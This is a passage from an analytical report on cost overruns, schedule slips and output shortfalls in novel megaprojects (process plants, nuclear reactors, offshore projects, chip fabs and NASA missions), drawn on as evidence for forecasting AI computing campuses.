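A plant can meet its budget and still produce too little. Owners typically assumed that a new plant would run at 85% to 95% of its design capacity after start-up. RAND measured average output from the seventh to the twelfth month after start-up. Of the 43 plants, 22 averaged less than 85% of design capacity, including ten that averaged half or less. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, while the other 34 averaged 66%.

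Low output can cost an owner more than a construction overrun does. Merrow and colleagues calculated that a shale-oil plant running at 85% of capacity could earn a 15% return by selling oil for less than $40 a barrel. At 50% of capacity, the oil would have to sell for more than $60 a barrel to earn the same return.

The best single predictor of output was the share of a plant's heat and mass balance equations based on numbers from commercial plants already running the same steps, rather than on theory. These equations describe how much energy and material enter and leave each step, and engineers use them to size the equipment. The share had a correlation of +0.76 with output but only +0.28 with the accuracy of cost estimates. By itself, it could account for about 58% of the variation in output but only 8% of the variation in the estimate ratio.

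One reason for the difference is that a crew can build a plant to a faulty design without noticing the fault. Merrow and colleagues report that design errors rarely delayed construction and usually became apparent at start-up.

RAND's equation for output has four terms:

P = 85.8 − 9.69S + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.9Z

P is output as a percentage of design capacity, S is the number of steps new to commercial use, and B is the percentage of balance equations taken from earlier plants. W is the difficulty of developing the waste handling, from 0 to 5. Z is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it processes liquids or gases. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in output, with a standard error of 9.3 percentage points.

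A liquids plant with two new steps and a waste score of 2 has an expected output of about 85% of capacity if 80% of its balance equations use operating data from earlier plants. If only 20% do, that falls to 65%, as large a drop as two more new steps would cause. If the plant also processes solids, expected output falls to 47%.

The number of new steps alone explained about 45% of the variation in output, and adding B raised this to 80%. The size of the increase surprised the team, who suspected that the position of the new step was the reason. If the last of ten steps is new, engineers can copy nearly all the flows from earlier plants. If the first step is new, they have to guess what it will send to the other nine, and a mistake there can leave all the later equipment the wrong size.

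Firms with good data might have had more experience with the technology, so RAND recorded whether each plant was the company's first use of it. This information did not improve the equation. A harder objection is that some materials are hard to handle and their behavior is hard to calculate. Plants that processed solids took 26% of their balance equations from earlier plants and averaged 49% of capacity, compared with 69% and 84% for other plants. The equation accounts for whether a plant processed solids, but not for which solids, and some are much more troublesome than others. More data would not have stopped a sticky powder from clogging a pipe, although it might have warned the designers.

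Sometimes somebody already knew of the problem that caused a failure, but the design didn't account for it. Merrow and colleagues list remarks that engineers make afterward, such as "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete." The team still thought that careful analysis would usually leave some problems unidentified, and that any highly innovative project that went smoothly had been partly lucky.

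They expected later plants of the same design to run much better if the designers waited for the pioneer to operate, received its data and avoided adding new improvements. The wait can be long. Hess (1985) concluded in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* that innovative process plants typically needed four or five years to overcome their basic performance problems.

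### Merrow's later projects

Merrow later founded Independent Project Analysis (IPA), a consultancy that compares companies' projects with its own database. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) draws on nearly 1,300 projects with some new technology, about thirty times as many as RAND had. The projects still come from process industries such as chemicals, refining and mining. IPA sells advice on the risks of new technology, and outsiders can't check the results because it keeps its data private.

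Each new step added an average of 3.1% to the cost overrun, measured from the estimate on which the owner approved full funding. Technology that was new only to the company added 8%. These effects are smaller than in RAND's pioneer example, partly because they are measured from a later estimate and partly because most of the projects were only slightly innovative. About half only combined existing steps in a new way. Each new step added 11% in oil refining, where companies innovate so rarely that they lose the skill, but much less in chemicals.

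Owners budgeted for little of the difference. For each new step, they raised the contingency, the reserve for surprises, by 0.3%, a tenth of the added overrun. Merrow thinks project teams understand the risk, and he blames the low contingencies on the politics of setting budgets. That fits the RAND study, in which some managers sent estimates back for being too high.

The larger database also changed one of RAND's conclusions. In 1981, RAND found that joining proven steps in a new combination had no clear effect on output. Merrow now finds that each new combination adds 2.7% to the cost overrun and half a month to start-up, and lowers output in months 7 to 12 by 4.7% of design capacity. The earlier sample showed a weak correlation in the same direction, so it was probably too small to detect the effect clearly. This may be the most relevant of Merrow's results for forecasts of AI campuses,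 because much of a campus consists of proven equipment in new combinations.

Merrow describes a project that planned to use wind power to make hydrogen and then convert it into a chemical that is easier to transport. Late in planning, the team realised they did not know whether the chemical plant could cut its output quickly when the wind dropped. If it couldn't, the project would need expensive backup power or a different design. The question held up planning for more than six months, even though the answer already existed elsewhere.

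Other answers require an experiment. One company tested its plastic recycling process in the laboratory with simulated waste. When the commercial plant was already under way, the company discovered that real waste contained contaminants such as cigarette butts and chewing gum, and that its process could not handle one of the contaminants. It had to stop and build a pilot plant, a small version of the full process. On a biofuels project, the team skipped the pilot plant to save time and tried to make up for missing data by adding a second reactor and extra catalyst. Deep into detailed engineering, they still could not make the heat and material balances add up, and they paused the project indefinitely.

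Even pilot plants often fail to provide the data. Merrow reports that complete pilot plants produced the essential information 70% of the time, compared with 40% for smaller units that tested only some of the steps. The complete plants cost about twice as much but took only a month longer to start producing data. Computer simulation works best for processes that use liquids and gases whose properties engineers already know. One such process, with two new steps, went successfully from the laboratory bench to a commercial plant 350,000 times larger.

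The materials a plant processed made a similar difference to output. Each new step reduced first-year output by 2.6% in plants that processed liquids or gases and by nearly 8% in plants fed with uniform solids. Plants with three new steps that processed mixed solids, such as raw ore or household waste, produced less than half of what their owners had planned. IPA (2023) noted in its newsletter that the average start-up times leave out plants that never reached steady operation, so the true results are worse than those averages imply.

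RAND studied cost and output, and reported much less about schedules. It found that start-up took seven months on average, twice the planned three and a half, although most plants finished it within four, so a few very slow ones raised the average. In later work that also covered construction schedules, Merrow found no apparent link between new technology and schedule slip. He attributes this to the priority companies give such projects. Almost half of those with significant new technology had permission to spend more to finish sooner, compared with about 30% of all projects. Extra money may not be enough to keep the largest projects on schedule, since the unsuccessful oil and gas megaprojects Merrow studied ran 30% late on average, according to the industry journal JPT.

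Start-up is harder to speed up with money, because engineers have to run the plant to find its faults. On ordinary-sized projects, much of the delay from novelty may therefore come after construction. Forecasters who use satellite images of an AI campus's roof and chillers to estimate when it will start operating could miss this delay.

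## Nuclear plants and offshore projects

A pair of large reactors can now cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than the process plants RAND studied. The first units of a new design often combine new technology with inexperienced suppliers and crews. Companies have built several units of two recent designs, the American AP1000 and the European EPR, so the later units can be compared with the first ones to see whether they did better.

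### The AP1000 in China and Georgia

The American company Westinghouse designed the AP1000 reactor to be simpler and faster to build. In an emergency, gravity and natural circulation cool it without operators or outside power. Factories make large modules that crews join on site. A 2006 paper forecast 42 months from first nuclear concrete, the pour that officially starts construction, to commercial operation. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of the first six units took at least eight and a half years.

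The table compares these plants with the EPRs. Costs are for two reactors, except at Olkiluoto and Flamanville, where they are for one. All costs are in the prices of the time unless marked otherwise.

| Reactor | First concrete | Planned opening | Actual opening | Early cost estimate | Latest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1, China (AP1000) | April 2009 | December 2013 | September 2018 | 32.4 billion yuan | 50 billion yuan |
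| Vogtle 3, Georgia (AP1000) | March 2013 | 2016 | July 2023 | $14 billion | about $35 billion |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland (EPR) | 2005 | 2009 | April 2023 | about €3 billion | about €11 billion |
| Flamanville 3, France (EPR) | 2007 | 2012 | December 2024 (grid connection) | €3.3 billion (2005 prices) | €13.2 billion (2015 prices) |
| Taishan 1, China (EPR) | 2009 | 2013 | December 2018 | 50 billion yuan | 85 billion yuan |
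| Hinkley Point C 1, England (EPR) | 2018 | 2025 | expected 2029 to 2031 | £18 billion (2015 prices) | £31–35 billion (2015 prices) |

Sanmen 1 took about twice its planned construction time, and much of the delay came late. In 2015, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the structure was complete, most of the equipment was in place and managers expected the reactor to open in September 2016. It opened about two years after that date. Suppliers had to redesign and retest its coolant pumps, and China added safety requirements after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

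The measured overrun at Vogtle depends on whose spending is included. The owners spent about $31 billion, 121% more than the original $14 billion. WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* adds the $3.7 billion that Westinghouse paid to leave the contract, for a total of nearly $35 billion. Spangler and colleagues put the overrun on that total at 150%, or 128% after adjusting for inflation. The two Sanmen reactors, which had the same design as Vogtle and similar delays, had a cost overrun of 54% before adjusting for inflation.

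Delays raise costs because owners pay interest during construction. *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000* (Shirvan, 2024) estimates Vogtle's "overnight" cost, which excludes interest, at $11,000 per kilowatt, or about $25 billion for both reactors. Financing probably accounts for most of the other $10 billion of Vogtle's total cost.

Crews at Vogtle started building before engineers had finished the design. The American licence was supposed to fix the design in advance, so design changes needed the regulator's approval, and the project filed more than 180 requests over almost the whole of construction. Inspectors also found inadequate quality control at a module factory in Louisiana, and the faulty work lost the project much of the time that modules should have saved. Shirvan thinks the overnight cost of the next pair of AP1000s could be 40% lower than Vogtle's. Experienced staff, a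 familiar licensing process and a complete design would account for about two-thirds of the reduction.

Outside events explain little of the result. Spangler and colleagues attribute 13 to 16 months of delay, out of about 130 months in total, to the pandemic and Westinghouse's 2017 bankruptcy, which together added only about 4% to the cost. Even these figures overstate the role of outside events, since Fortune (2023) reports that construction delays drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy.

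At V.C. Summer in South Carolina, the owners abandoned two more AP1000s in 2017 after spending more than $9 billion. An audit by the engineering firm Bechtel had found that the design was "often not constructible".

The American crews could learn little from Sanmen because they poured their first concrete more than five years before it opened. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that Westinghouse was trying to support eight first-of-a-kind AP1000s in two countries at once.

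### The EPR in Europe and China

The EPR is one of the largest reactors ever built, at about 1,600 MW. It has four separate sets of safety equipment and a basin to catch molten fuel. Two EPRs, Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3, were long delayed. Olkiluoto 3 opened 14 years late, and Flamanville 3 joined the grid 12 years late. Flamanville 3's cost overrun was roughly 250% after adjusting for general inflation.

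As at Sanmen, forecasts remained poor near the end. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (Locatelli, 2018) gave 2019 as the expected opening date for both plants. Physical faults held up both of them. The Finnish owner later found cracks in the feedwater pumps during test operation, and the French utility EDF had to repair faulty welds in the pipes that carry steam from the reactor.

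The two reactors at Taishan did better than the European plants. Taishan 1 began construction after both of them and opened before either, although it was five years late. In *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, the Harvard researcher Shangwei Liu says the plant's cost rose from 50 billion to 85 billion, a 70% overrun. The transcript gives these amounts in dollars, but they are almost certainly in yuan.

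EDF projected in January 2024 that Hinkley Point C, despite this earlier experience, would cost 72% to 94% more than originally estimated, in constant prices, and that its first reactor would be four to six years late. EDF said British rules had required about 7,000 design changes, which added 25% more concrete and 35% more steel. Much of the first unit was therefore new, although the EPR was an existing design. EDF also said work on the second reactor was going 20% to 30% faster than on the first.

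### Where the money went

A reactor can overrun because it is new, but American reactors also became more expensive as companies built more of them. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and calculated a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. If cost is proportional to x^(−b), where x is that capacity, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b).

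Industry guidelines assume a learning rate of about 6%, which would make plants 17% cheaper after three doublings. The measured rate was −115%, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15, and three doublings would make a plant about ten times as expensive. Rules, wages and designs changed over the same decades, so experience may not have caused the increase.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also looked separately at the four American designs with more than 8 GW of capacity, because an average over all designs could hide savings within each one. Costs rose in all four. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth.

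To find the causes, they divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. An account's share of the increase is its rise in cost divided by the rise for the whole plant. If supervision went from $10 million to $30 million while the plant went from $100 million to $200 million, supervision's share would be 20%.

Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the actual increase. These include engineering offices, on-site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the labour and materials that go directly into the plant. The reactor design had stayed the same, so the growth came mostly from organising, checking and revising construction. Government cost accounts from 1988 attributed the growth to new safety rules, constant redesign, rework and low morale, but did not measure how much each contributed.

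Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. From 1976 to 1987 its dimensions stayed the same, but the amount of steel installed per hour of labour fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by half. After 1987 the main cause of the cost increase was the design of the AP1000 reactor. Its passive cooling required the steel shell to stand apart from the concrete, and the shell had to be five times as thick.

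They attribute roughly 30% of the building's cost increase to research and design changes and 70% to what happened on site. Direct interference from safety inspection and compliance accounted for about 30% of the total increase. Regulation was therefore an important cause but not the main one, although its exact share is uncertain because safety also motivated some of the design changes. The building made up only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, so these shares may not apply to the rest of it.

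Most of these figures describe how costs grew from one plant to the next, not how far a plant exceeded its own estimate. Labour productivity affects both. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed, and steel 3 to 4 times more slowly. An estimate based on those guidelines would have been far too low even with a perfect list of materials. An earlier survey found that workers at American nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials, worked in crowded areas or had to wait for other crews.

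### Whether repetition helps

In France, a central regulator and a single utility built reactors in standard series. In *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) find that costs stayed level within each series and rose when France moved to a larger, more complex model. They report that French costs at least doubled between the 1960s and the 2000s, while American costs rose about tenfold. Repetition can help a forecaster even when it doesn't make plants cheaper, because the next unit's budget is easy to set if it costs the same as the last one.

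Nuclear construction costs in China halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since. Liu credits local supply more than experience, because plants cost less when they used a larger share of Chinese equipment and labour. Some Chinese components cost half as much as imports. For one of the two main Chinese designs, Liu found no statistically significant learning. For the other, costs fell, but builders were also using more local parts and building four or six units together. China's experience and its share of local parts grew over the same period, so the data can't fully separate their effects.

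Liu and colleagues say that South Korea cut costs with a similar approach. It has also built plants faster than the world median since 1990. But Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently verified cost data are largely missing for both countries. South Korea's record worsened when it changed designs. The first APR1400, a larger model, opened at Shin Kori in 2016, about three years late, after the owner had to replace safety cables whose test certificates had been forged.

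The AP1000 is a more direct test. In China's second series, crews reached the early construction milestones in 48% less time on average. They installed the top of the containment vessel after 797 days, compared with 1,641 in the first series. Spangler and colleagues expect the whole project to speed up by a similar amount. But the first four Chinese units took another four and a half years after that milestone, with problems in the pumps and testing during that period. It won't be clear whether China has solved those problems until the second-series reactors start to open in 2027.

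Shidao Bay's first unit, a larger Chinese version of the AP1000, joined the grid after 1,961 days, 39% sooner than the average for the first series. It was about eight months behind its plan, a much shorter delay than at Sanmen.

The US Department of Energy estimated that Unit 4 at Vogtle cost about 20% less than Unit 3. Hot functional testing, which runs the plant's systems at operating temperature before fuel is loaded, took 94 days on Unit 3 and 42 on Unit 4, according to Reuters Events' *Vogtle’s troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*. The intervals between construction milestones were not consistently shorter for Unit 4, but the two units shared a workforce, so delays on one held up the other.

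Repetition therefore seems to help most when the design, suppliers, crews and rules all stay the same. The United States has not maintained those conditions. When Vogtle was finished in 2024, no other reactor was under construction in the country, so many of its workers had no similar project to go to.

### Reactors for data centres

Shirvan expects the next American AP1000s to take 80 to 96 months from first concrete. Technology companies have mostly backed smaller reactors with less familiar designs and earlier promised dates.

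| Buyer | Reactor developer | Announced | Promise at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Kairos Power | October 2024 | First reactor by 2030, 500 MW by 2035 |
| Amazon | X-energy | October 2024 | More than 5 GW by 2039 |
| Meta | TerraPower | January 2026 | First two of up to eight reactors as early as 2032 |
| Meta | Oklo | January 2026 | First phase of a 1.2 GW site as early as 2030 |

These agreements mostly support development or reserve future power, unlike the firm orders for Vogtle. All four designs use a coolant other than ordinary water, so American utilities have little recent experience with them. Microsoft made a less novel choice in 2024, agreeing to buy power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart.

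Small reactors could eventually gain from factory production, but Flyvbjerg told Inside Climate News, in *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, that it was reasonable to expect the first ones to run late and over budget like their predecessors. Shirvan advises against starting with four units at once, because the first unit's problems would spread to the others. If TerraPower's first reactors for Meta were delayed as long as Sanmen 1 was, they would open around 2037.

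### Offshore oil and gas

Oil companies have built offshore platforms for decades, but they keep moving to deeper water and more difficult reservoirs. In 2003, Merrow found that about half of offshore projects costing more than $1 billion succeeded. By 2011 he had a larger sample of oil and gas megaprojects, and *Oil and Gas Industry Megaprojects* reports that only 22% of them succeeded. The success rate for megaprojects in other process industries stayed at about 50%.

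In Oil & Gas IQ's interview *4 Out Of Every 5 Oil & Gas Megaprojects Fail. But why?*, Merrow counts a project as a success if its real cost grows by less than 25%, it slips by less than a year and it produces more or less as planned. This test is fairly generous, since a project could be 24% over budget and 11 months late and still pass.

The 78% that failed had an average cost overrun of 33% after inflation. Almost two-thirds of them, or about half of all the megaprojects, had serious production problems in the first two years. Merrow says the projects with these problems typically produced less than half of what their owners had planned.

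Merrow mainly blames management, not new technology. He says geologists, well engineers and platform designers worked too separately, and companies rushed their planning. *The Particulars of Megaprojects*, which draws on the same research, reports that the median schedule was 13% shorter than the benchmark for comparable projects. Merrow says that despite this haste, the failed projects ended up slower than the successful ones.

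In JPT, Merrow adds that projects with the best early planning succeeded more than 60% of the time. Some of that success may be because easier projects are also easier to plan. But many of the failures came from problems the industry already knew how to avoid.

*Spotlight on oil and gas megaprojects*, a 2014 report by the consulting firm EY, also found that overruns were common. It covers 365 projects, including pipelines, refineries and gas terminals on land. Among those with data, 64% were over budget and 73% were late. Their expected costs were on average 59% above the initial estimates, and could still rise because the projects were unfinished.

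The same projects' combined cost rose from $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion, or about 42%. The average percentage was higher because projects with small initial estimates tended to have larger percentage overruns. Some may have had small estimates only because their planners had left things out. In a separate sample of 20 projects, EY measured from the budget at the final investment decision and found an average overrun of 23%. The later baseline explains at least part of the difference.

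Breaking Energy names the Kashagan oil field, in Kazakhstan's part of the Caspian Sea, as an extreme case. The water there is shallow and freezes in winter, so the companies developing the field built artificial islands instead of ordinary platforms. The oil comes up under high pressure with gas that contains large amounts of hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and can crack steel. The companies first aimed to start production in 2005.

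Production began in September 2013, after the companies had spent roughly $50 billion, and stopped within weeks because a gas pipeline leaked. Investigators found that hydrogen sulphide had cracked the steel. The companies replaced about 200 kilometres of oil and gas pipelines and restarted the field in October 2016. Everyone involved had known that the gas was dangerous to steel, but they did not learn that these pipes would fail until gas was flowing through them.

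### Offshore wind

Most offshore wind turbines stand on foundations fixed to the seabed. Denmark opened the first such farm in 1991 with 11 turbines, and by the end of 2024 the world had about 83 GW of offshore wind. A large farm repeats the same foundation and turbine dozens of times, so crews can learn from mistakes on the first few. Flyvbjerg considers this repetition the main reason that wind projects overrun so little. His 13% average combines farms on land and at sea, so it probably understates the risk offshore, where crews need special ships and calm weather.

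In deeper water, turbines have to float on platforms anchored to the seabed. Floating farms totaled less than 0.3 GW at the end of 2024, and most were small demonstrations. The turbines are similar to fixed ones, but the platforms, the moorings and the power cables that move with them are newer, and developers still use several competing platform designs.

The largest floating wind farm by then was Hywind Tampen, which supplies Norwegian oil platforms with power from 11 turbines. Its owner, Equinor, planned to finish in 2022. Faulty steel in four tower sections made the crew miss that year's calm season, and the last turbines started in 2023. Fixed turbines have towers too, so the delay is weak evidence about the risk of putting turbines on floating platforms. Forecasters can use the record of fixed turbines for the towers and blades, but they will have few results for the other parts until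 developers finish more full-size floating farms.

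## Chip factories and spacecraft

Chip supply limits how much computing power AI companies can install. Chipmakers sometimes take a manufacturing process that works at home and set it up in another country, much as a floating wind farm puts a familiar turbine on a new kind of platform. Their factories, called fabs, make chips by putting discs of silicon through hundreds of steps, and the share of chips that work is called the yield. Process names such as "4 nm" refer to a generation of technology, not the size of any part of the chip. Some companies now want to put AI computing power in orbit. Spacecraft are often one of a kind, and engineers can rarely repair them after launch.

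### Three American chip projects

TSMC of Taiwan, Intel of the United States and Samsung of South Korea have all announced large American fabs since 2020.

| Fab | First production target | Latest date | Slip | Main reasons for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Less than a year | Labour, permits, gaps in supply |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | About a year | Partly a wait for demand and subsidies |
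| Intel Ohio, first fab | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 (planned) | 5 to 6 years | Deliberate slowdown |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | Second half of 2024 | Early 2027 (planned) | About 2½ years | Too few customers |

TSMC (2020) announced that it planned to start building a factory in Arizona in 2021 and begin production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman moved production to 2025 because the company couldn't find enough skilled workers to install equipment, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*. TSMC brought in specialists from Taiwan, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) puts the start of commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024. The factory beat its revised date and just met its original one. A forecaster who relied on news reports from 2023 would have recorded a longer delay than actually occurred.

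TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said building the company's US plant took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, according to South China Morning Post's *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip technology ahead of Taiwan*. He blamed a shortage of skilled workers, gaps in the supply chain and a lack of regulations for building chip plants. TSMC paid experts to work with local officials on the missing regulations. This produced 18,000 rules and cost $35 million, according to The Star's *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025).

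Poor yields do not seem to have caused any of the delay. The City of Phoenix describes the first fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan, and Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from the plant in 2026, which would be hard with poor yields. Both the city and Apple, however, have an interest in good news about the plant.

TSMC's planned spending in Arizona has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion, mostly because the company added fabs. Wei has acknowledged cost overruns without giving a figure for the first fab, so outsiders can't calculate its overrun.

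TSMC (2022) planned to start production at the second fab in 2026. In January 2024 the company delayed this to 2027 or 2028 and said its plans depended partly on customer demand and American subsidies. It later settled on 2028, then moved the date up to the second half of 2027 when American customers asked for chips sooner, so at least some of the delay was the company's choice.

The structure was complete in 2025, about two years before production was due to start. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) explains that TSMC must first install equipment and get the line to make usable chips consistently, and that customers must then test their own designs on it.

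The date for installing equipment has slipped slightly. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) cited a plan to start installation between July and September 2026, and said that testing the lines and increasing output could take up to another year. By July, Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) put the start of installation in the fourth quarter. If testing and increasing output take the full year, TSMC has almost no time to spare.

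Intel's delay in Ohio is much longer and has little to do with construction problems. Intel (2022) announced two fabs for more than $20 billion, with production in 2025, and warned that the pace would depend heavily on federal subsidies. It later moved the date to 2027. Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* (2025) gives still later dates of 2030 or 2031 for the first fab and 2032 for the second. Intel said it was building more slowly to match demand and could speed up if customers appeared. Fortune (2025) also mentions the company's financial problems and the departure of its chief executive.

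The estimated cost of Intel's New Albany project has risen to $28 billion, about 40% more than the first estimate, without adjusting for inflation. Intel had spent just over $5 billion by the end of 2025. In WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026), a county official said that, as far as he knew, Intel had not ordered the chipmaking machines, which take about two years to arrive. The machines account for most of a fab's cost, so Intel can keep building the shell and put off the larger expense. Yield problems have not caused any of the delay, because there is no production line yet.

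In November 2021, Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, with production due to start in the second half of 2024. It slowed the installation of equipment because it had too few customers, and switched the plant from a 4 nm process to a newer 2 nm one. In July 2025, it won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla. Samsung plans to start the plant by the end of 2026 and reach full-scale production in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026). *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reported in November that crews were still installing and testing equipment.

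Low yields could still delay Samsung. It began making 2 nm chips in South Korea only in late 2025, and Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that the company has yet to show competitive yields and steady output in Texas.

The longest delays in the table are thus the weakest evidence about how long fabs take to build. Forecasters who include Intel's six years in a reference class would overestimate the risk of construction delay for a company with customers waiting. A forecast of chip supply still needs to allow for such delays, because pausing a fab also delays its output.

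### Building in Taiwan and the United States

Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives figures on typical fab build times from Exyte, an engineering company that designs and builds fabs.

| Place | Months before construction starts | Months of construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 |
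| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 |

A chip factory takes 19 months longer to plan and build in the United States than in Taiwan. Eight of those months come before construction, when companies prepare designs and wait for permits, so faster permits alone would close less than half the gap. The other 11 come during construction, which in Taiwan continues around the clock.

Exyte says construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, though equipment prices are similar. An advanced fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the structure. If the structure costs $5 billion in the United States and half that in Taiwan, building in the United States adds about $2.5 billion, or roughly 14% of the Taiwanese fab's total cost. A construction overrun on an AI campus likewise raises the total cost by a smaller percentage, because the total includes the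 chips.

Slow construction causes a schedule slip only if the planners expected it to be faster. In Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*, the head of United Integrated Services, a Taiwanese builder that works for TSMC, said his company had underestimated operating costs, the wait for permits and the detail that American blueprints require. In Taiwan, experienced crews know each step and can work from simpler drawings. The company's experience there was therefore a poor reference class for Arizona.

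### Why chipmakers copy their own factories

A process that works in one fab can fail in another because small faults accumulate. Suppose chips go through 500 steps and each step spoils 0.1% of them. The yield is then 0.999^500, or about 61%. If a slightly different machine or gas supply raises the loss at each step to 0.2%, the yield falls to about 37%. Engineers would struggle to find the cause because every step would still look almost perfect.

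Intel's answer, adopted around 1990, was a policy called "Copy Exactly!" Engineers perfect a process in one fab and then reproduce everything that might affect it in the next, including machine models, settings, pipe routes and staff training. They copy a detail even when they see no reason it should matter, and anyone who wants to change something has to justify it. They compare the two fabs in stages, starting with inputs such as gas flow and temperature, then the thickness of each layer, and finally the finished chips. If the inputs match but a layer doesn't, they know roughly where to look for the cause.

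This policy protects a new fab against some unknown unknowns. The first fab may work partly because of a pipe length that nobody considered, and a copy will have the same pipe length. For a related reason, the process plants RAND studied did better when their designers had data from plants already running the same steps. But copying also reproduces the original's faults, and engineers may have to postpone improvements.

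TSMC struggled to build in Arizona but got good yields soon after starting production. This may be because it copied a 4 nm process it had already used in Taiwan for several years, which helped with yields but not with getting permits or finding local electricians. Samsung has had much less time with its 2 nm process, so its engineers in Texas may be copying one that still has faults.

### NASA's major projects

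NASA usually has no working original to copy. Every year, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reviews NASA projects that cost more than $250 million. GAO's *NASA* (2026) covers 18 projects whose hardware NASA was building or testing. Together they were nearly $4.7 billion over their development budgets and 14 years behind schedule, an average delay of about nine months per project.

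NASA sets these baselines after preliminary design, so they resemble the estimates Flyvbjerg uses from the decision to build. They also include reserves beyond those the project manager controls, so a project with an official overrun has used up both sets.

Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts around the Moon, accounted for 73% of the total overrun. It was about $3.5 billion, or 51%, over its baseline of $6.8 billion. It launched in April 2026, and the most recent delay, of seven months, cost $261 million. GAO's *NASA* (2025) also found that since 2009 most completed projects had avoided significant overruns, but three of 53 accounted for almost half of the total.

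Two other projects, the X-59 quiet supersonic aircraft and the NISAR radar satellite built with India, added more than $600 million and 6.5 years. The X-59 first flew in October 2025, 45 months after its original target but only 12 months after a target NASA set later. NISAR was delayed partly because a rocket failed on an unrelated Indian mission and engineers had to check that NISAR's rocket did not have the same fault.

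Some projects finish early. IMAP, a probe that studies particles from the Sun, launched three months ahead of its committed date with $22 million of its development reserves unspent.

The annual totals can improve even if NASA's forecasts don't. Orion, the X-59 and NISAR account for about two-thirds of the delay and almost nine-tenths of the overrun, and all three will leave the list in 2027. Cancelled projects also leave the list, and NASA has stopped work on an upgraded version of its Moon rocket that was expected to go $229 million over budget. New projects pull the average down because they rarely report problems in their first year.

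### The James Webb Space Telescope

Webb is an infrared telescope with a mirror 6.5 metres wide. The telescope was too large to fit inside a rocket, so engineers folded the mirror and its five-layer sunshield, which is the size of a tennis court, for launch. It works about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it.

In the late 1990s NASA hoped to build the James Webb Space Telescope for between $500 million and $1 billion and launch it in 2007. It did not set a formal baseline until 2009, and it later replaced that baseline twice. Webb launched on 25 December 2021, at a total cost of about $9.7 billion including operations. The costs below are not adjusted for inflation.

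| Baseline | Estimated cost | Planned launch | Cost overrun | Schedule slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $4.96 billion | June 2014 | 95% | 90 months |
| 2011 | $8.84 billion | October 2018 | 9% | 38 months |
| 2018 | $9.66 billion | March 2021 | About 0% | 9 months |

About $3.9 billion of the James Webb Space Telescope's $4.7 billion overrun was already in the 2011 estimate, before engineers had assembled the telescope. An independent panel concluded in 2010 that the main causes were poor budgeting and management, and that the technical work had gone well. The original budget left out work that NASA knew it would need and had too little in reserve.

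The later delays came largely from testing. In December 2016 engineers stopped a vibration test after sensors picked up unexpected movement, which they traced to the mechanisms that held the folded sides of the mirror. In 2017 the sunshield tore in several places when technicians practised unfolding it, and some of its cables had enough slack to snag. In 2018, after a test with noise as loud as a launch, technicians found that screws and washers had come loose from the sunshield's covers.

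Some of the problems came from human error rather than Webb's novelty. Workers failed to tighten fasteners properly, cleaned thruster valves with the wrong solvent, and damaged other parts by applying too much voltage. Tom Young, who led a second independent review in 2018, said such errors had added about $600 million and 18 months to the project. A better plan might have prevented some of them, but NASA could not have identified these specific mistakes from the drawings.

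Webb had 344 parts or steps that could each have ruined the mission if they failed, and most were involved in unfolding the telescope. It unfolded successfully in January 2022. The loose fasteners alone could have stopped the sunshield from opening, but the successful unfolding doesn't prove that every test was worth its cost.

### SpaceX's test flights

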